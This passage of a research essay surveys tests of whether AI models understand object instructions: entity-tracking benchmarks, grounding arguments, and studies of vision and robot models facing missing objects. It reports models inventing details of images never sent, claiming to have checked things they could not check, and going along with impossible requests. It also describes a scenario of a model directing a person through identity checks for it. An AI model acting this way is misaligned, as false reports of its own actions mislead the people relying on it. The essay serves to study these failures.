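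There is no correct list of things to associate with "justice", though, so an unusual list is not a mistake in the way that calling a polar bear black is. Part of the difference may be a style that models pick up when developers train them to be helpful, since versions without that training came moderately closer to people. The main results also concern abstract nouns, so they do not show that a model describing a mug would leave out its warmth or weight.

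### Similar answers by different routes

Blind people are an imperfect guide to text-only models because they have other senses. Speed and colleagues asked 17 people who had been blind from birth or early childhood, and 17 sighted people, how much people experience various things through each sense. On a scale from 0 to 5, the average rating for sight was 4.09 among the blind participants and 4.36 among the sighted, but the difference was not reliable. The blind participants gave touch a higher average rating than the sighted did, 3.35 compared with 2.74. Animals were an exception to this difference in touch ratings, probably because few people have handled animals such as alligators or storks.

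Speed and colleagues suggest that touch helps blind people build up concepts for which they lack visual information. They can feel shape, size and texture, though not colour. But a blind person who has held strawberries and books already knows that objects have surfaces, and needs only to learn from words that those surfaces have one more property. A text-only model has to learn about the surfaces from words too. The studies of blind people therefore show that a person can understand a good deal about colour without seeing it, but they don't show that a system with no senses could do the same.

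Blind people who give the same answers as sighted people may also reach them differently. Speed and colleagues cite brain scans in which colour and action concepts activated temporal regions in blind participants but an area involved in early vision in sighted ones. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* describes work in which blind adults' brains responded differently to "rainbow", which they know only from others, than to "rain", which they can feel. Their response to "rainbow" also differed from their response to an abstract word such as "freedom", so words for things they have never perceived are not simply abstract to them.

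Researchers can bring a language model's ratings closer to people's by training it on human ratings, without giving it a new sense or a body. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on people's ratings of how words relate to the senses and movement. On words left out of this training, the similarity between the model's ratings and people's rose from .192 to .724. Training on Dutch ratings raised the score for English words to .577, so the model had learned more than a list of English words and numbers.

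Wu and colleagues also trained a version on questions and answers about sensory properties. That version improved only slightly at giving ratings, and on 5 of the 11 features it did no better than the original. The model trained on ratings may therefore have learned, in part, how people fill in this kind of questionnaire. Training on ratings could close the gap that Xu and colleagues measured without making a model better at answering other questions about what a mug feels like to hold.

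## Which tests can a text-only model be given, and where do they fail?

Ratings of how strongly people connect "mug" with their hands concern mugs in general, but an instruction usually concerns one particular mug, and following it means keeping track of where that mug is and what has happened to it. The experiments with animals and infants produced four criteria for tracking an absent object in this way. A text-only model can be tested on some of them.

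| Criterion | Can a text-only model take the test? | Version for the green mug | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick out the object when it appears | No; it can only choose between written descriptions | "One is green with a handle and the other is flat and white. Which is the mug?" | Whether it could recognise a mug, since it has only matched words with words |
| Report that the object is absent | Only for a scene described in words | "The shelf holds two bowls and nothing else. Is the mug on it?" | Whether it could tell that a real shelf had no mug on it |
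| Revise what it knows from words alone | Yes, fully | "The handle has broken off. How would you pick the mug up now?" | Little, since the children who heard that Lucy was wet also had only words to go on at the time |
| Use the word apart from any one command | Yes, within language | Asking for the mug, denying that it is there, or explaining what "upend the mug" would involve | Whether it could do any of these things to a mug |

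### Seven boxes

Researchers have tested the third criterion most thoroughly, usually by describing some objects, moving them about in writing and asking where they are now. Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, designed a version that much of the later work builds on. A text lists the contents of seven boxes and then gives up to twelve instructions, each of which puts an object into a box, removes one or moves one. The model has to complete a sentence such as "Box 3 contains". A shorter example with three boxes works like this:

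| Text so far | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening description | mug, key | bell | book |
| Move the mug from Box 1 to Box 2 | key | bell, mug | book |
| Put the spoon into Box 1 | key, spoon | bell, mug | book |
| Remove the bell from Box 2 | key, spoon | mug | book |
| Move the contents of Box 2 to Box 3 | key, spoon | nothing | book, mug |

The last instruction is the hardest, because it does not name the mug. No sentence in the text mentions the mug and Box 3 together, so a model that only collected the objects named near "Box 3" would leave the mug out. Kim and Schuster put instructions of this kind in a separate, harder version of the test.

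A system can do well on a careless version of this test without following any instructions. Each instruction changes at most two of the seven boxes, so after the first one, copying the opening description would still give the right answer for at least 71 per cent of them. Kim and Schuster found this problem in a 2021 study by Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas, which probed language models for the state of a described situation. In one of its experiments, about beakers of coloured liquid, a probe identified about three quarters of the states correctly. But 62.7 per cent of the beakers were still in their starting state, and many of the others were empty, which a single instruction to drain them could reveal. On the 12.4 per cent of cases that required tracking, the probe was right 3.1 per cent of the time.

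Kim and Schuster therefore scored changed and unchanged boxes separately, and accepted an answer only if it listed every object in the box and no others. GPT-3 and Google's Flan-T5 mostly repeated the opening description. A GPT-3.5 model followed the instructions, and after seven changes to a box it still listed the contents correctly more than a quarter of the time. It did nearly as well when the two worked examples in its prompt used different wording and objects from the test, so it was probably not just filling in a template.

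The GPT models that passed had all trained on a lot of computer code, in which variables change value from line to line. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) repeated the test on open models. It found reliable tracking only in models with at least 7 billion parameters and a lot of code in their training, according to a summary in Drożdż and Heilbron's *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026).

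### Tidying a room

Drożdż and Heilbron suspected that tests that use numbered boxes measure something closer to running a program than to reading. So they wrote short stories in which someone tidies her room, puts a key in a basket, notices a photo there and moves one or both elsewhere. They tested 48 people as well as models, which nobody had done before.

On open questions, people's accuracy fell from 87.2 per cent with one object in one place to 65.0 per cent with three objects moving between places. Two models from 2024, Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (72 billion), stayed close to 100 per cent throughout. On an easier version with two options, a model with only 410 million parameters did about as well as people. The models were not relying on which objects usually go in which containers, because their accuracy changed by no more than 3 percentage points when "wallet"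 was replaced with an invented word such as "gallel", or with something that doesn't fit in a drawer, such as "volcano" or "happiness".

People were at a disadvantage in this comparison because they had 40 seconds to read a story and 15 seconds to answer, whereas a model can refer back to any word as it answers. Kim and Schuster, who had no trouble with their own test when they could reread, had already suggested that a fair comparison would let people do the same. The smallest model's result is also less impressive than it sounds, because in some of the published examples the wrong option had the character taking the object out of a container that the story had never mentioned. A model could reject that option because the word was new, without tracking where anything was.

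### Removed from everywhere

High scores on these tests do not show how a model keeps track of objects. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked inside CodeLlama, a model with 13 billion parameters, as it worked on the boxes. Just before the model answered, a probe for the contents of the box in question was right almost 90 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A probe for the location of every object found fewer than 30 per cent of the objects mentioned in the text, compared with about 12 per cent for guessing. The model apparently gathered what it needed once it knew which box the question was about, rather than keeping an inventory of all the boxes as it read.

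The children who heard the news about Lucy may have worked in the same way, so this is not a failure to understand. But Tang and colleagues found that the model took a shortcut with the word "remove". It marked the removed object as gone from everywhere, not just from the box in the instruction. In Kim and Schuster's test each object appears only once, so the shortcut never causes a mistake. Tang and colleagues wrote new tests in which the shortcut would cause mistakes, and counted how often the model left out an object that should have been in its answer. The examples here use a mug.

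| Situation | CodeLlama, 13 billion parameters | Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| The mug is in Box 3, and the instruction is to remove it from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% |
| Box 0 and Box 3 each hold a mug, and the instruction is to remove the one in Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% |
| The mug is removed from Box 1 and then put in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% |

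The first row is a false-premise instruction, and leaving out the mug is not clearly wrong, because a helpful listener might suppose that the speaker had confused the two boxes and wanted the mug gone. The omissions in the other two rows can't be defended this way. When Tang and colleagues erased the mark inside the model, the object returned to the answer in 59 to 74 per cent of the failures in the first two situations, so the mark was probably the main cause of those failures.

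CodeLlama's "remove" was therefore a learned response, and researchers had to inspect the model's internals to find out which change of cues would expose it. Llama 3.1's 1 per cent in the last row suggests that part of the problem disappears in larger models, though both models are now old and had to answer without reasoning first.

### How many moves before the mug is lost?

In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) ran a similar test on 33 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Four coloured objects start at places A to D, and each line of text swaps two of them. If the red object starts at A and the lines are "Swap the objects in A and B" and "Swap the objects in B and C", it ends up at C. Dai and Fan made the list longer until a model could no longer give an object's correct location.

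With reasoning switched off, OpenAI's models managed only four to seven swaps, and seven of the models tested were unreliable at every length. Dai and Fan also asked two easier questions at around each model's limit. The models correctly identified the two places named in the last swap 89 per cent of the time, and they gave the right answer 96 per cent of the time when the question stated the final arrangement. Beyond the limit, their answers to the original question were right only 20 per cent of the time, slightly below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The models could read the instructions and answer the question, but they failed to combine the swaps.

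Reasoning raised the limit in 12 of the 13 models that could run with or without it, typically by a factor of 4.6, although most of the runs with reasoning ended before Dai and Fan could determine the limit precisely. Having to answer without reasoning first is therefore a fair excuse for most of these failures, as it was for counting letters.

Dai and Fan also ran an experiment close to that of altering a model's record of a kitchen. They gave an open model, Gemma 4, a history of two swaps, then replaced part of its internal activity with activity from a different history. Depending on the version, 28 to 59 per cent of its answers about the affected objects then matched the other history, compared with 13 to 39 per cent after a dummy replacement. The model still quoted the real first swap every time it was asked what that swap had been. When it could reason before answering, it went back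 over the text and gave the correct location in 38 of 39 cases. The internal record therefore affects the answer, but the model can rebuild that record from the text.

Even the reasoning models fail at some tasks when the text is very long. In *LEAPS*, Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and three other commercial models on tracking balls hidden under cups as the cups are shuffled, using descriptions that ran to half a million tokens. The models were almost perfect at finding a stated fact in a text of that length, but on the cups task and two similar ones they often did no better than crude strategies such as guessing.

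The instructions prohibited code, and Yen and colleagues allowed about 16,000 tokens for reasoning, far too few to write out every swap. One open model, from the Qwen family, tried to do so on a shorter text and ran out of tokens at swap 817. Doubling the allowance for some open models did not help, but 32,000 tokens is still very few for working through a text of 64,000 tokens or more. Yen and colleagues point out that a person with enough paper and patience could get every answer right, whereas their test measured what models can do with very little room for written work.

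### Drawing a dax

Sahlgren and Carlsson count drawing among the ways to show understanding of an instruction. A text-only model can draw by writing the coordinates of shapes, which a program turns into a picture. Lederman and Mahowald used a simple version of this when they had models make and describe pictures made out of keyboard characters. Drawing requires more detail than prose does, because a writer can mention a mug on a shelf without deciding where the handle goes.

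Suppose the model draws a shelf as a rectangle whose top is at height 44. If the mug is on the shelf, its lowest point must also be at height 44, and a program can check this without anyone judging the picture. If the next instruction is to turn the mug upside down, the opening should then be at 44 and the base above it.

Mugs are too familiar for this to be a strict test, since many programs on the web draw one. An invented object would make the test stricter. For example, a "dax" could be a cup with a handle that sticks down 5 units from its base. To stand it on the shelf at height 44, the model has to start the body of the cup at 49. A model that draws an ordinary mug and labels it "dax" will start the body at 44 and push the handle through the shelf.

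The same method works for arranging objects. The user could ask the model to place a kettle, a glass and a wooden spoon on a shelf so that nothing breakable is near the edge. The prompt does not identify the breakable objects, so the model has to supply that information itself.

A bad drawing would be difficult to interpret because a text-only model cannot see what it draws. A person who draws a mug can look at the result and move the handle, but a single arithmetic error by the model could leave the cup in the wrong place. A good drawing would show that the model can work out shape and position from words, but not that it could identify the object in the world.

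### What the text cannot supply

When Ake, the dolphin, pressed the No paddle, there was a pool that either contained the ball or didn't. A text-only model has only a description to go on, so reporting that something is absent is a different task. Someone looking at a shelf that holds only two bowls could say that there is no mug on it, but someone who has only read "There are two bowls on the shelf" should say that the sentence doesn't mention a mug, because writers leave things out. A fair test would therefore include scenes that mention the mug, scenes that rule it out and scenes that leave the matter open, and it would give no credit for a confident "no" on the last kind.

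The second difficulty is that the prompt has to describe the object, and the description may contain the answer. A model that reads that a mug is green and then says so has shown very little. Kim and Schuster drew up conditions to prevent this. The model should not be able to guess the answer from what usually happens in ordinary text, where eggs tend to end up in bowls, or from a single word, as when "drain" reveals that a beaker is empty. Any worked examples should share few words with the test, and the model should not be able to pass by substituting new names into them. These conditions can be met for questions about location, because a series of moves can have a result that no sentence states, but they are harder to meet for questions about what the object is like.

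Describing an action also differs from performing it. If a model writes "I put the mug on the shelf" in a story about an imaginary kitchen, the mug is on the shelf, because it exists only in the story. A tester can check whether the model contradicts an earlier sentence, for instance by shelving a mug that has already been smashed. But the model cannot try to shelve the mug and fail, the way a person can try a backflip and fail. Sahlgren and Carlsson also give the example of a person with a heavy load who calls out "Door!" A listener shows that he has understood by opening it. A text-only model could write that it is opening the door, but the door would stay shut.

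Outside a story, such a sentence is false. A text-only model asked to check whether a mug is still on the shelf may reply that it has checked. Its training text contains many such replies, written by people who could look at shelves. The claim would be false even if the mug were there. But it would be poor evidence that the model misunderstands "mug" or "check", because people who know what checking is also say they have checked when they haven't. It does show that the model's reports about its own actions need separate evidence, such as a record of what it did.

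Not moving the mug is weaker evidence still, as it is for the person on the telephone.

### Which system took the test?

Many of these limits disappear if the model has tools. Chen and colleagues distinguish four levels at which to specify the system that is supposed to understand.

A *base system* is a general technique or architecture. "Do language models understand instructions?" is a question about base systems, like asking whether human beings understand language, and no test of a single model can settle it. A *trained system* is one particular model after training, with its parameters fixed. An *embedded system* is a trained model that can use outside help, such as a search engine, a calculator or a person who guides its reasoning. The human equivalent is a graduate who understands logic when she has pencil and paper. In a *distributed system*, the model and its tools or human partners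 count as one unit. The understanding need not be in any one part, just as the scientific community might understand something that no single scientist does.

Yen and colleagues forbade code, which kept their test close to the level of the trained system. A model that could write and run a short program would pass the cups test easily, since the program would only have to apply each swap in turn. We could then say that the model understood the rules of the game, because it wrote them down correctly, and that the embedded system knew where the ball was. But we would not know whether the model alone could have followed the ball.

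Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, argues that evaluations should test the whole system that people use, not the bare model. On a set of questions about genes, a model that could consult scientific databases scored 0.83, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Combining a model with a person does not always improve results. In a 2024 trial that Lin describes, doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnosis than doctors with conventional resources, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors with conventional resources. In a later trial, the doctor and the AI first assessed each case separately, and the AI then combined the two assessments. Those doctors scored 82 to 85 per cent, against 75 per cent for doctors with conventional resources. A combined system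 can therefore do worse than one of its parts, and its performance depends on how the parts work together.

Even the software that passes messages to a model can affect the result. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) had an open model, gpt-oss, carry out MD5, a standard procedure that turns a file into a short code through a long chain of calculations. The model kept track of its progress across 196 tool calls when the software returned its earlier reasoning to it at each turn. Without that reasoning, the same model with the same prompt almost always failed, and putting the reasoning text in its ordinary messages did not help. Some providers' software returns the reasoning and some does not, so two testers could reach opposite conclusions about what they thought was the same system.

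Tools can also provide the missing contrast between present and absent objects. Suppose a text-only model can manage the files on a computer, and a user tells it to move "budget" into the folder "taxes". If the file is missing, the model can discover this by listing the folders. It can then report the absence of something that could have been there, as Ake did, and a tester can check the log to see whether it looked. Moving the file is a performed action, and it can fail. A text-only model with tools can therefore take all four kinds of test on files, although it still reads the list of files as text.

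### Grounding without a body

For Searle, a list of files would be just more symbols coming through the slot. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, think that such symbols can be enough. By grounding they mean that symbols get consistent meanings from things outside the symbol system, and by embodiment they mean being located in the physical world. They argue as follows:

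1. An agent is intelligent if it has motivation, can predict what will happen, understands causes and learns from experience.
2. Prediction needs no grounding, as language models show. The other three do, because an agent needs feedback from outside to know which states are better and what its actions bring about.
3. That feedback can come from any environment with consistent rules, including a digital one.
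4. Intelligence therefore requires grounding but not a body.

In one imagined scenario, a language model on a server writes its own tools, browses the internet and tries to earn a set amount of money by selling software and data processing. A cooperative person transfers funds and passes identity checks for it, but only on its instructions.

Ma and Narayanan show at most that the four properties are sufficient for intelligence, but the claim that grounding is *required* depends on their being necessary. The example also relies on a human body. In Chen and colleagues' terms, the system that earns the money is distributed, and part of it has hands and a passport. Ma and Narayanan would answer that all the ideas come from the model. That is a good reply to the question of who is intelligent, but a weaker one to the question of what can be done without a body.

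Ma and Narayanan describe several groups of opponents. Supporters of embodied cognition, such as the roboticist Rodney Brooks, hold that an intelligent agent has to deal with the real world. Others, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, would accept a virtual body in a simulation of physics. The philosophers Hubert Dreyfus and Michael Polanyi argued that physical experience contains more than anyone can put into symbols or words. Ma and Narayanan reply that digital signals can reproduce continuous ones as finely as human senses can detect, and that AI systems have learned about gravity from images alone. They concede that a body may be the only practical way to acquire a feel for physical things, but maintain that an agent could be intelligent without it.

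That last reply concerns intelligence and does not carry over to understanding instructions. An agent that works only with files may understand "move the file" as well as anyone without any sense of how a full mug tilts. But "carry the mug to the shelf without spilling" is about the very thing Ma and Narayanan say the agent could do without. A text-only model can give sensible advice about spilling, but nothing in its environment would spill if the advice were wrong.

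## Do cameras and robot bodies repair the test?

A robot carrying a full mug can spill it, and a model with a camera can be wrong about whether a mug is on the shelf. Several recent experiments make use of this by removing whatever a question or an instruction is about and recording whether the system notices.

### Questions about pictures that nobody sent

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested how models answer questions about an image when none is attached. Its 200 questions were of the kind people ask about images, such as what is written on a licence plate, and the models had no warning that the image was missing. They included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which were among the leading models in late 2025. On average, the models confidently described details of the non-existent image more than 60 per cent of the time. Gemini 3 Pro read out a Texas licence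 plate, BYR 3342, and counted exactly 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify an object in the sky, one model answered Saturn, another Mars and a third the Moon.

Asadi and colleagues call an answer a *mirage* when it treats a missing image as if it were present. When they added a routine instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, which falsely implied that there was some, most of the models produced mirages 90 to 100 per cent of the time. The models detected the missing image more often in ordinary chat products than when the researchers' software contacted them directly, so the fault depends partly on the setting.

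A model can also be right about a picture it never received. Asadi and colleagues measured how often this happens with a *mirage score*:

$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}} \times 100\%$$

MMMU-Pro tests academic subjects with 1,730 questions about images. GPT-5.1 answered 76.0 per cent of them correctly with the images and 47.9 per cent (829 questions) without them. Its mirage score, the accuracy without images divided by the accuracy with them, was therefore about 63 per cent. Across six tests, four models kept 70 to 80 per cent of their accuracy on average without the images.

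These scores look worse than they are, because a model can get some answers right by guessing. MMMU-Pro offers four options per question, so random guessing would get 25 per cent right, which is a third of GPT-5.1's accuracy with images. Subtracting those 25 points from both accuracies leaves 22.9 points without images and 51.0 with them, a ratio of 45 per cent. Another of the six tests has only yes-or-no questions, so a model that answered every question correctly with images would still have a mirage score of 50 per cent if it guessed at random without them.

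A high score may also reflect the wording of the questions more than the model's abilities. If the wording gives the answer away, a model can answer without the image, even if it makes full use of the image when it has one. To find out how much the wording gives away, Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays with the X-rays removed. On new questions from the same collection, it beat every leading multimodal model they tested and beat radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average. It did this without seeing any X-rays, by learning patterns in how people and programs had written the questions.

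GPT-5.1 did worse when the researchers told it the image was missing and asked for its best guess. On MMMU-Pro, its accuracy fell in 23 of the 30 subjects and rose in only 5. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model that proceeds as if it had an image picks up patterns in the question that it doesn't use when it knows it is guessing. The comparison is imperfect because the request to guess also asked the model to write down its reasons. Still, the result means that test designers who weed out easy questions by asking a model to guess will miss some of them.

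Asadi and colleagues therefore removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without being told to guess, which eliminated about three quarters of the questions in each of three tests. Chance again explains a good part of the loss. If three models guessed independently among four options, at least one would correctly answer $1 - (3/4)^3$, or 58 per cent, of the questions, however carefully written.

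On a microscopy test with five options per question, GPT-5.1's accuracy *with* images fell from 61.5 per cent on the full test to 15.4 per cent on the remaining questions, which all three models had got wrong from the text alone. Guessing would be expected to score 20 per cent. A model that kept relying on the text after receiving the image would repeat its mistakes, which would explain a score below chance.

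*Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that a single answer does not show whether the model used the image, so it compares each answer with the one the same model gives without the image.

### Why ignoring the picture costs so little

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to the way developers train these models. Let $Q$ be a question, $V$ the image and $A$ the answer. Training penalises a model for giving the correct answer a low probability. The best possible model that ignores images does worse on this measure than the best model that uses them, but only by

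$$I(A; V \mid Q) = H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V)$$

Here $H(A \mid Q)$ is the uncertainty about the answer for someone who knows only the question, and $H(A \mid Q, V)$ is the uncertainty left after they also see the image. Suppose the question is "Is there a mug on the shelf?" and the answer is yes for 95 per cent of the training images. The uncertainty before seeing the image is then about 0.29 bits, so a model that ignores the image misses only that much information about the answer. If the answer were yes for half the images, it would miss a full bit.

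Training data also rarely include blank or wrong images, so the model gets little training in how to respond to them. Ahmed and colleagues propose that the model answers as though it had the image that usually goes with such a question. This would explain a worrying result in *Mirage*. When Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose non-existent medical images, its answers were heavily biased towards disease, including heart attacks and skin cancer. Collections of medical images contain a lot of disease because doctors keep the images that show an abnormality.

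The same reasoning applies to robots, except that the redundant part is usually the instruction. If a scene with a mug and a shelf always comes with the same instruction in training, a robot can do the right thing without the instruction. *LangForce* (2026) trained a robot model on camera images alone and tested it on 24 tabletop tasks. The model succeeded 44.6 per cent of the time, compared with 47.8 per cent for a model that also had instructions.

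### Reaching for the usual place

LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, is the most widely used test of vision-language-action models. Its test scenes are almost identical to its training scenes, with only tiny changes in object positions, so the arm in *LIBERO-PRO* could score well and still grasp at a bottle that was no longer there. When the researchers replaced the bottle with alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup.

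*LIBERO-PRO* tested three models, OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, which succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time on the original tasks but often scored at or near zero when objects changed places or the task changed slightly. The models could put a bowl on the stove or turn the stove on, but they consistently failed when told to do both in one instruction.

In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026), robot arms also moved every time they were given empty, neutral or meaningless instructions. The paper tested π0.5 and two versions of another model, GR00T N1.7, with 200 trials per condition. With the original instructions, the same models succeeded in 92.5 to 96.0 per cent of trials.

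Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Seeing Is Not Reaching* that the words of an instruction make a difference to some of these robot models but not to others. They recorded where the gripper first closed in two kinds of altered scene. In one, the requested object swapped places with another while the instruction stayed the same. Five of the six models went almost exclusively to the requested object's old place. The sixth, π0.5, usually did too, but it reached the object itself in 42 of 200 trials.

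That result alone can't show whether the scene or the instruction sent the arm to the old place, so the researchers also kept the scene the same and asked for a different object in it. Suppose this scene always came with a request for milk during training, and the new request is for butter, which stood somewhere else in the scenes where it was requested. An arm that follows the scene will go to the milk. An arm that has linked the word "butter" to a place will go to that place, whatever is there now. Only an arm that uses the camera to find the named object will go to the butter.

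OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA followed the scene. π0, π0-FAST and, in most trials, π0.5 went to the place where the requested object had stood in training. The words did affect what this second group did, but they selected a location rather than an object. Training could hardly have prevented this, because when a bottle never moves, training rewards an internal state that tracks its location as much as one that tracks the bottle. If, as Coelho Mollo and Millière hold, a state is about whatever training selected it to track, it is unclear whether the robot's word "bottle" is about bottles.

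π0.5 turned out to have both kinds of state. Zhang and colleagues measured its attention, which is how strongly the network draws on one part of its input while it processes another. When they moved a wine bottle, the share of attention from the bottle's name to the bottle's new position rose from 0 to 30 per cent. The network had located the bottle, and yet the arm usually went to the old place.

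They then blocked, one at a time, two routes by which the instruction can affect the movement. In the first, the words help to pick out the named object in the image. In the second, they affect the action directly. By a stricter count than before, the unaltered model reached the moved object in 29 of 200 trials. This fell to 0 when they blocked the image route and rose to 64 when they blocked the direct route. In the original scenes, the model succeeded in 199 of 200 trials with the direct route blocked, so ordinary testing would never have revealed the harm that route does.

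As with the network that lost track of its taxi, π0.5's failures can be discounted when judging whether it can find a bottle from its name, but not when judging whether it follows the instruction. Zhang and colleagues also strengthened the image route and suppressed the direct one without retraining, which raised the share of trials in which the arm reached the moved object from 22.0 to 52.6 per cent. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) uses a similar but less targeted correction that strengthens the effect of the whole instruction. It reports that scene shortcuts occur on real robots as well as in simulation.

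### Declining when the object is missing

The arms in these experiments could only move. Other tests use systems that can also reply in words, so they can easily say that something is missing. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* showed models a photograph from a robot's camera with an instruction that the robot should not carry out, and asked what they would do as the robot. The 6,069 instructions fell into eight categories. The table gives the share that each model declined. The middle column covers requests for something that is already the case, such as turning off a monitor that is off.

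| Model | Missing object | Already the case | All eight categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.2% | 28.5% | 39.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.4% | 7.2% | 26.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 47.7% | 15.5% | 18.8% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 31.7% | 7.0% | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.4% | 3.6% | 12.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 23.2% | 7.6% | 9.2% |

The researchers chose missing objects that would have looked out of place in the scene, such as a rubber duck, so that their absence would be easy to spot. GPT-5.4 still went along with nine requests in ten. GPT-5.4 Mini did worse with more reasoning, declining 12.7 per cent of the requests for missing objects with reasoning switched off and 4.6 per cent at the highest setting. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* suggests a model that reasons for longer finds more ways to make an impossible plan sound workable.

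The standard prompt may partly explain the low rates of declining, since it told each model to respond as a robot attempting to complete the task. When the researchers added a paragraph that presented declining as acceptable, the rate on a sample of 1,000 instructions rose from 18.2 to 90.8 per cent for Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 and from 15.4 to 88.3 per cent for GPT-5.4 Mini.

The models may have been able to detect all along that the duck was missing, and the paragraph may only have allowed them to report it. Or it may have made them decline everything. The benchmark can't distinguish these explanations because every instruction in it calls for declining, so a program that always refused would get a perfect score. Herman's team avoided this problem with the dolphin Ake by also asking about objects that were in the pool.

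Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, paired 1,636 questions that a robot could not answer from what it had seen with 1,636 that it could. In one example, a user asks whether the bathroom floor is wet, and the robot says it is dry without having been in the bathroom. The best model withheld an answer on 42.79 per cent of the unanswerable questions, compared with 91.17 per cent for people.

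### Declaring absence too early

A robot can also make the opposite mistake and answer "not found" after seeing one bare table. *VLN-NF* tests for both errors in simulated versions of real buildings. It pairs each instruction that names an object in a particular room with one that names a plausible object absent from that room. A language model wrote the second instruction in each pair, and an object detector checked every view of the room for the new object. People who audited a sample found errors in fewer than 2 per cent of cases.

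The robot has to reach the room, search it and then answer FOUND or NOT-FOUND. It scores nothing unless it reaches the right room and gives the right answer. If it does both, its score for that instruction is

$$C \cdot \frac{\ell}{\max(p, \ell)} \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{p}{\ell}\right)$$

where $C$ is the share of the room's objects that came into view, $\ell$ is the length of a reasonable search and $p$ is the length of the robot's own search. Suppose a reasonable search has length 10. A robot that stops after 5, having seen 60 per cent of the objects, scores 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3, even if its answer is right. One that sees everything but wanders for 20 scores 0.5.

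In buildings not used for training, the best average score was 6.1 out of 100, achieved by ROAM, the researchers' own system, which combines a trained navigator with GPT-3.5. A version with GPT-4o was right more often but searched for longer, and averaged 5.6. These language models are now old, and the low scores reflect trouble reaching the right room as much as trouble with absence. The GPT-4o version reached the room 62.6 per cent of the time, and both reached it and answered correctly 41.4 per cent of the time. Once in the room, it was right about two times in three, whereas always giving the same answer would be right about half the time.

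Some of the premature denials occur because systems that learn to search by imitation tend to stop too soon. They get no signal that marks the end of a search, because many different searches would have been reasonable. When ROAM with GPT-3.5 wrongly answered NOT-FOUND, it had never reached the right room in 55.7 per cent of cases, had failed to recognise the object in 31.0 per cent, and had searched badly in 13.3 per cent. So in over half of these cases the robot was mistaken about where it was, and the object might well have been missing from the room it was in.

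### A failed task is not a refusal

A robot arm that can't speak could still show that it had noticed a missing object by stopping. In *ConflictVLA-Bench*, Hou, Wu and Chang (2026) tested eight vision-language-action models for this behaviour. They altered 40 LIBERO tasks to produce 1,413 instructions that no robot could properly carry out. Some contradicted themselves, some named absent objects, some misdescribed where things were, and some required physically impossible actions. They paired each run with one in which the same model started from the same position with a valid instruction.

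When the instruction named an object that was not there, the models still had the arm complete the *original* task with the usual object 64.3 per cent of the time on average. A person who thought the speaker had used the wrong word might do the same, but would probably ask first.

When the arm did not complete the original task, it had mostly still set off for the same object and then missed or fumbled it, a pattern that Hou and colleagues call *Failed Persistence*. To check whether these runs were refusals, they took only cases in which the model had succeeded with the valid instruction, and compared how far the gripper moved towards the original object under the valid and faulty instructions. If it normally gets 38 centimetres closer and now gets 30 centimetres closer, the ratio is 30/38, or 0.79. Across all four types of faulty instruction, the average ratio in the failed runs was between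 0.59 and 0.74, depending on the model. The first 20 movements also stayed close to the normal ones. The ratios varied widely around these averages, so a few of the failures may have been something more like stopping.

Prompting the model to check the premises first did not help much. π0-FAST's rate of completing the original task under faulty instructions fell by 20.8 percentage points, but its success rate with valid instructions fell by 38.8 points. The benchmark's inclusion of valid instructions showed that the prompt had disrupted the model without making it better at telling faulty instructions from valid ones.

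When Ake pushed a person to the No paddle because the surfboard was missing, she did what she still could of the instruction and reported that the rest was impossible. None of these robots did anything comparable. But Herman's team had taught Ake to use the paddle, whereas a standard robot arm trains only on demonstrations in which somebody moves it to do a task. Developers can give a model the equivalent of the paddle by training it to decline.

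### Does training a model to decline give it another habit?

Ahmed and colleagues tried this with ten open multimodal models. They paired each training question with its proper image, a blank one, a wrong image of the same type (another chest X-ray, for example) and a wrong image of a different type. For the last three, they trained the models to reply that the question could not be answered from the image. On new questions with blank or wrong images, the models produced mirages in 45.0 to 88.2 per cent of cases before training and 2.9 to 18.1 per cent afterwards.

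They also retrained one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on different parts of this material. The first three columns of figures give the rate of mirages for each kind of bad image, and the last gives how often the model declined to answer when it had the correct image.

| Training examples | Blank | Wrong, same type | Wrong, other type | Declined with the right image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
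| Right images only | 100.0% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0.0% |
| Right and blank images | 0.0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0.0% |
| Right images, some with unanswerable questions | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 0.4% |
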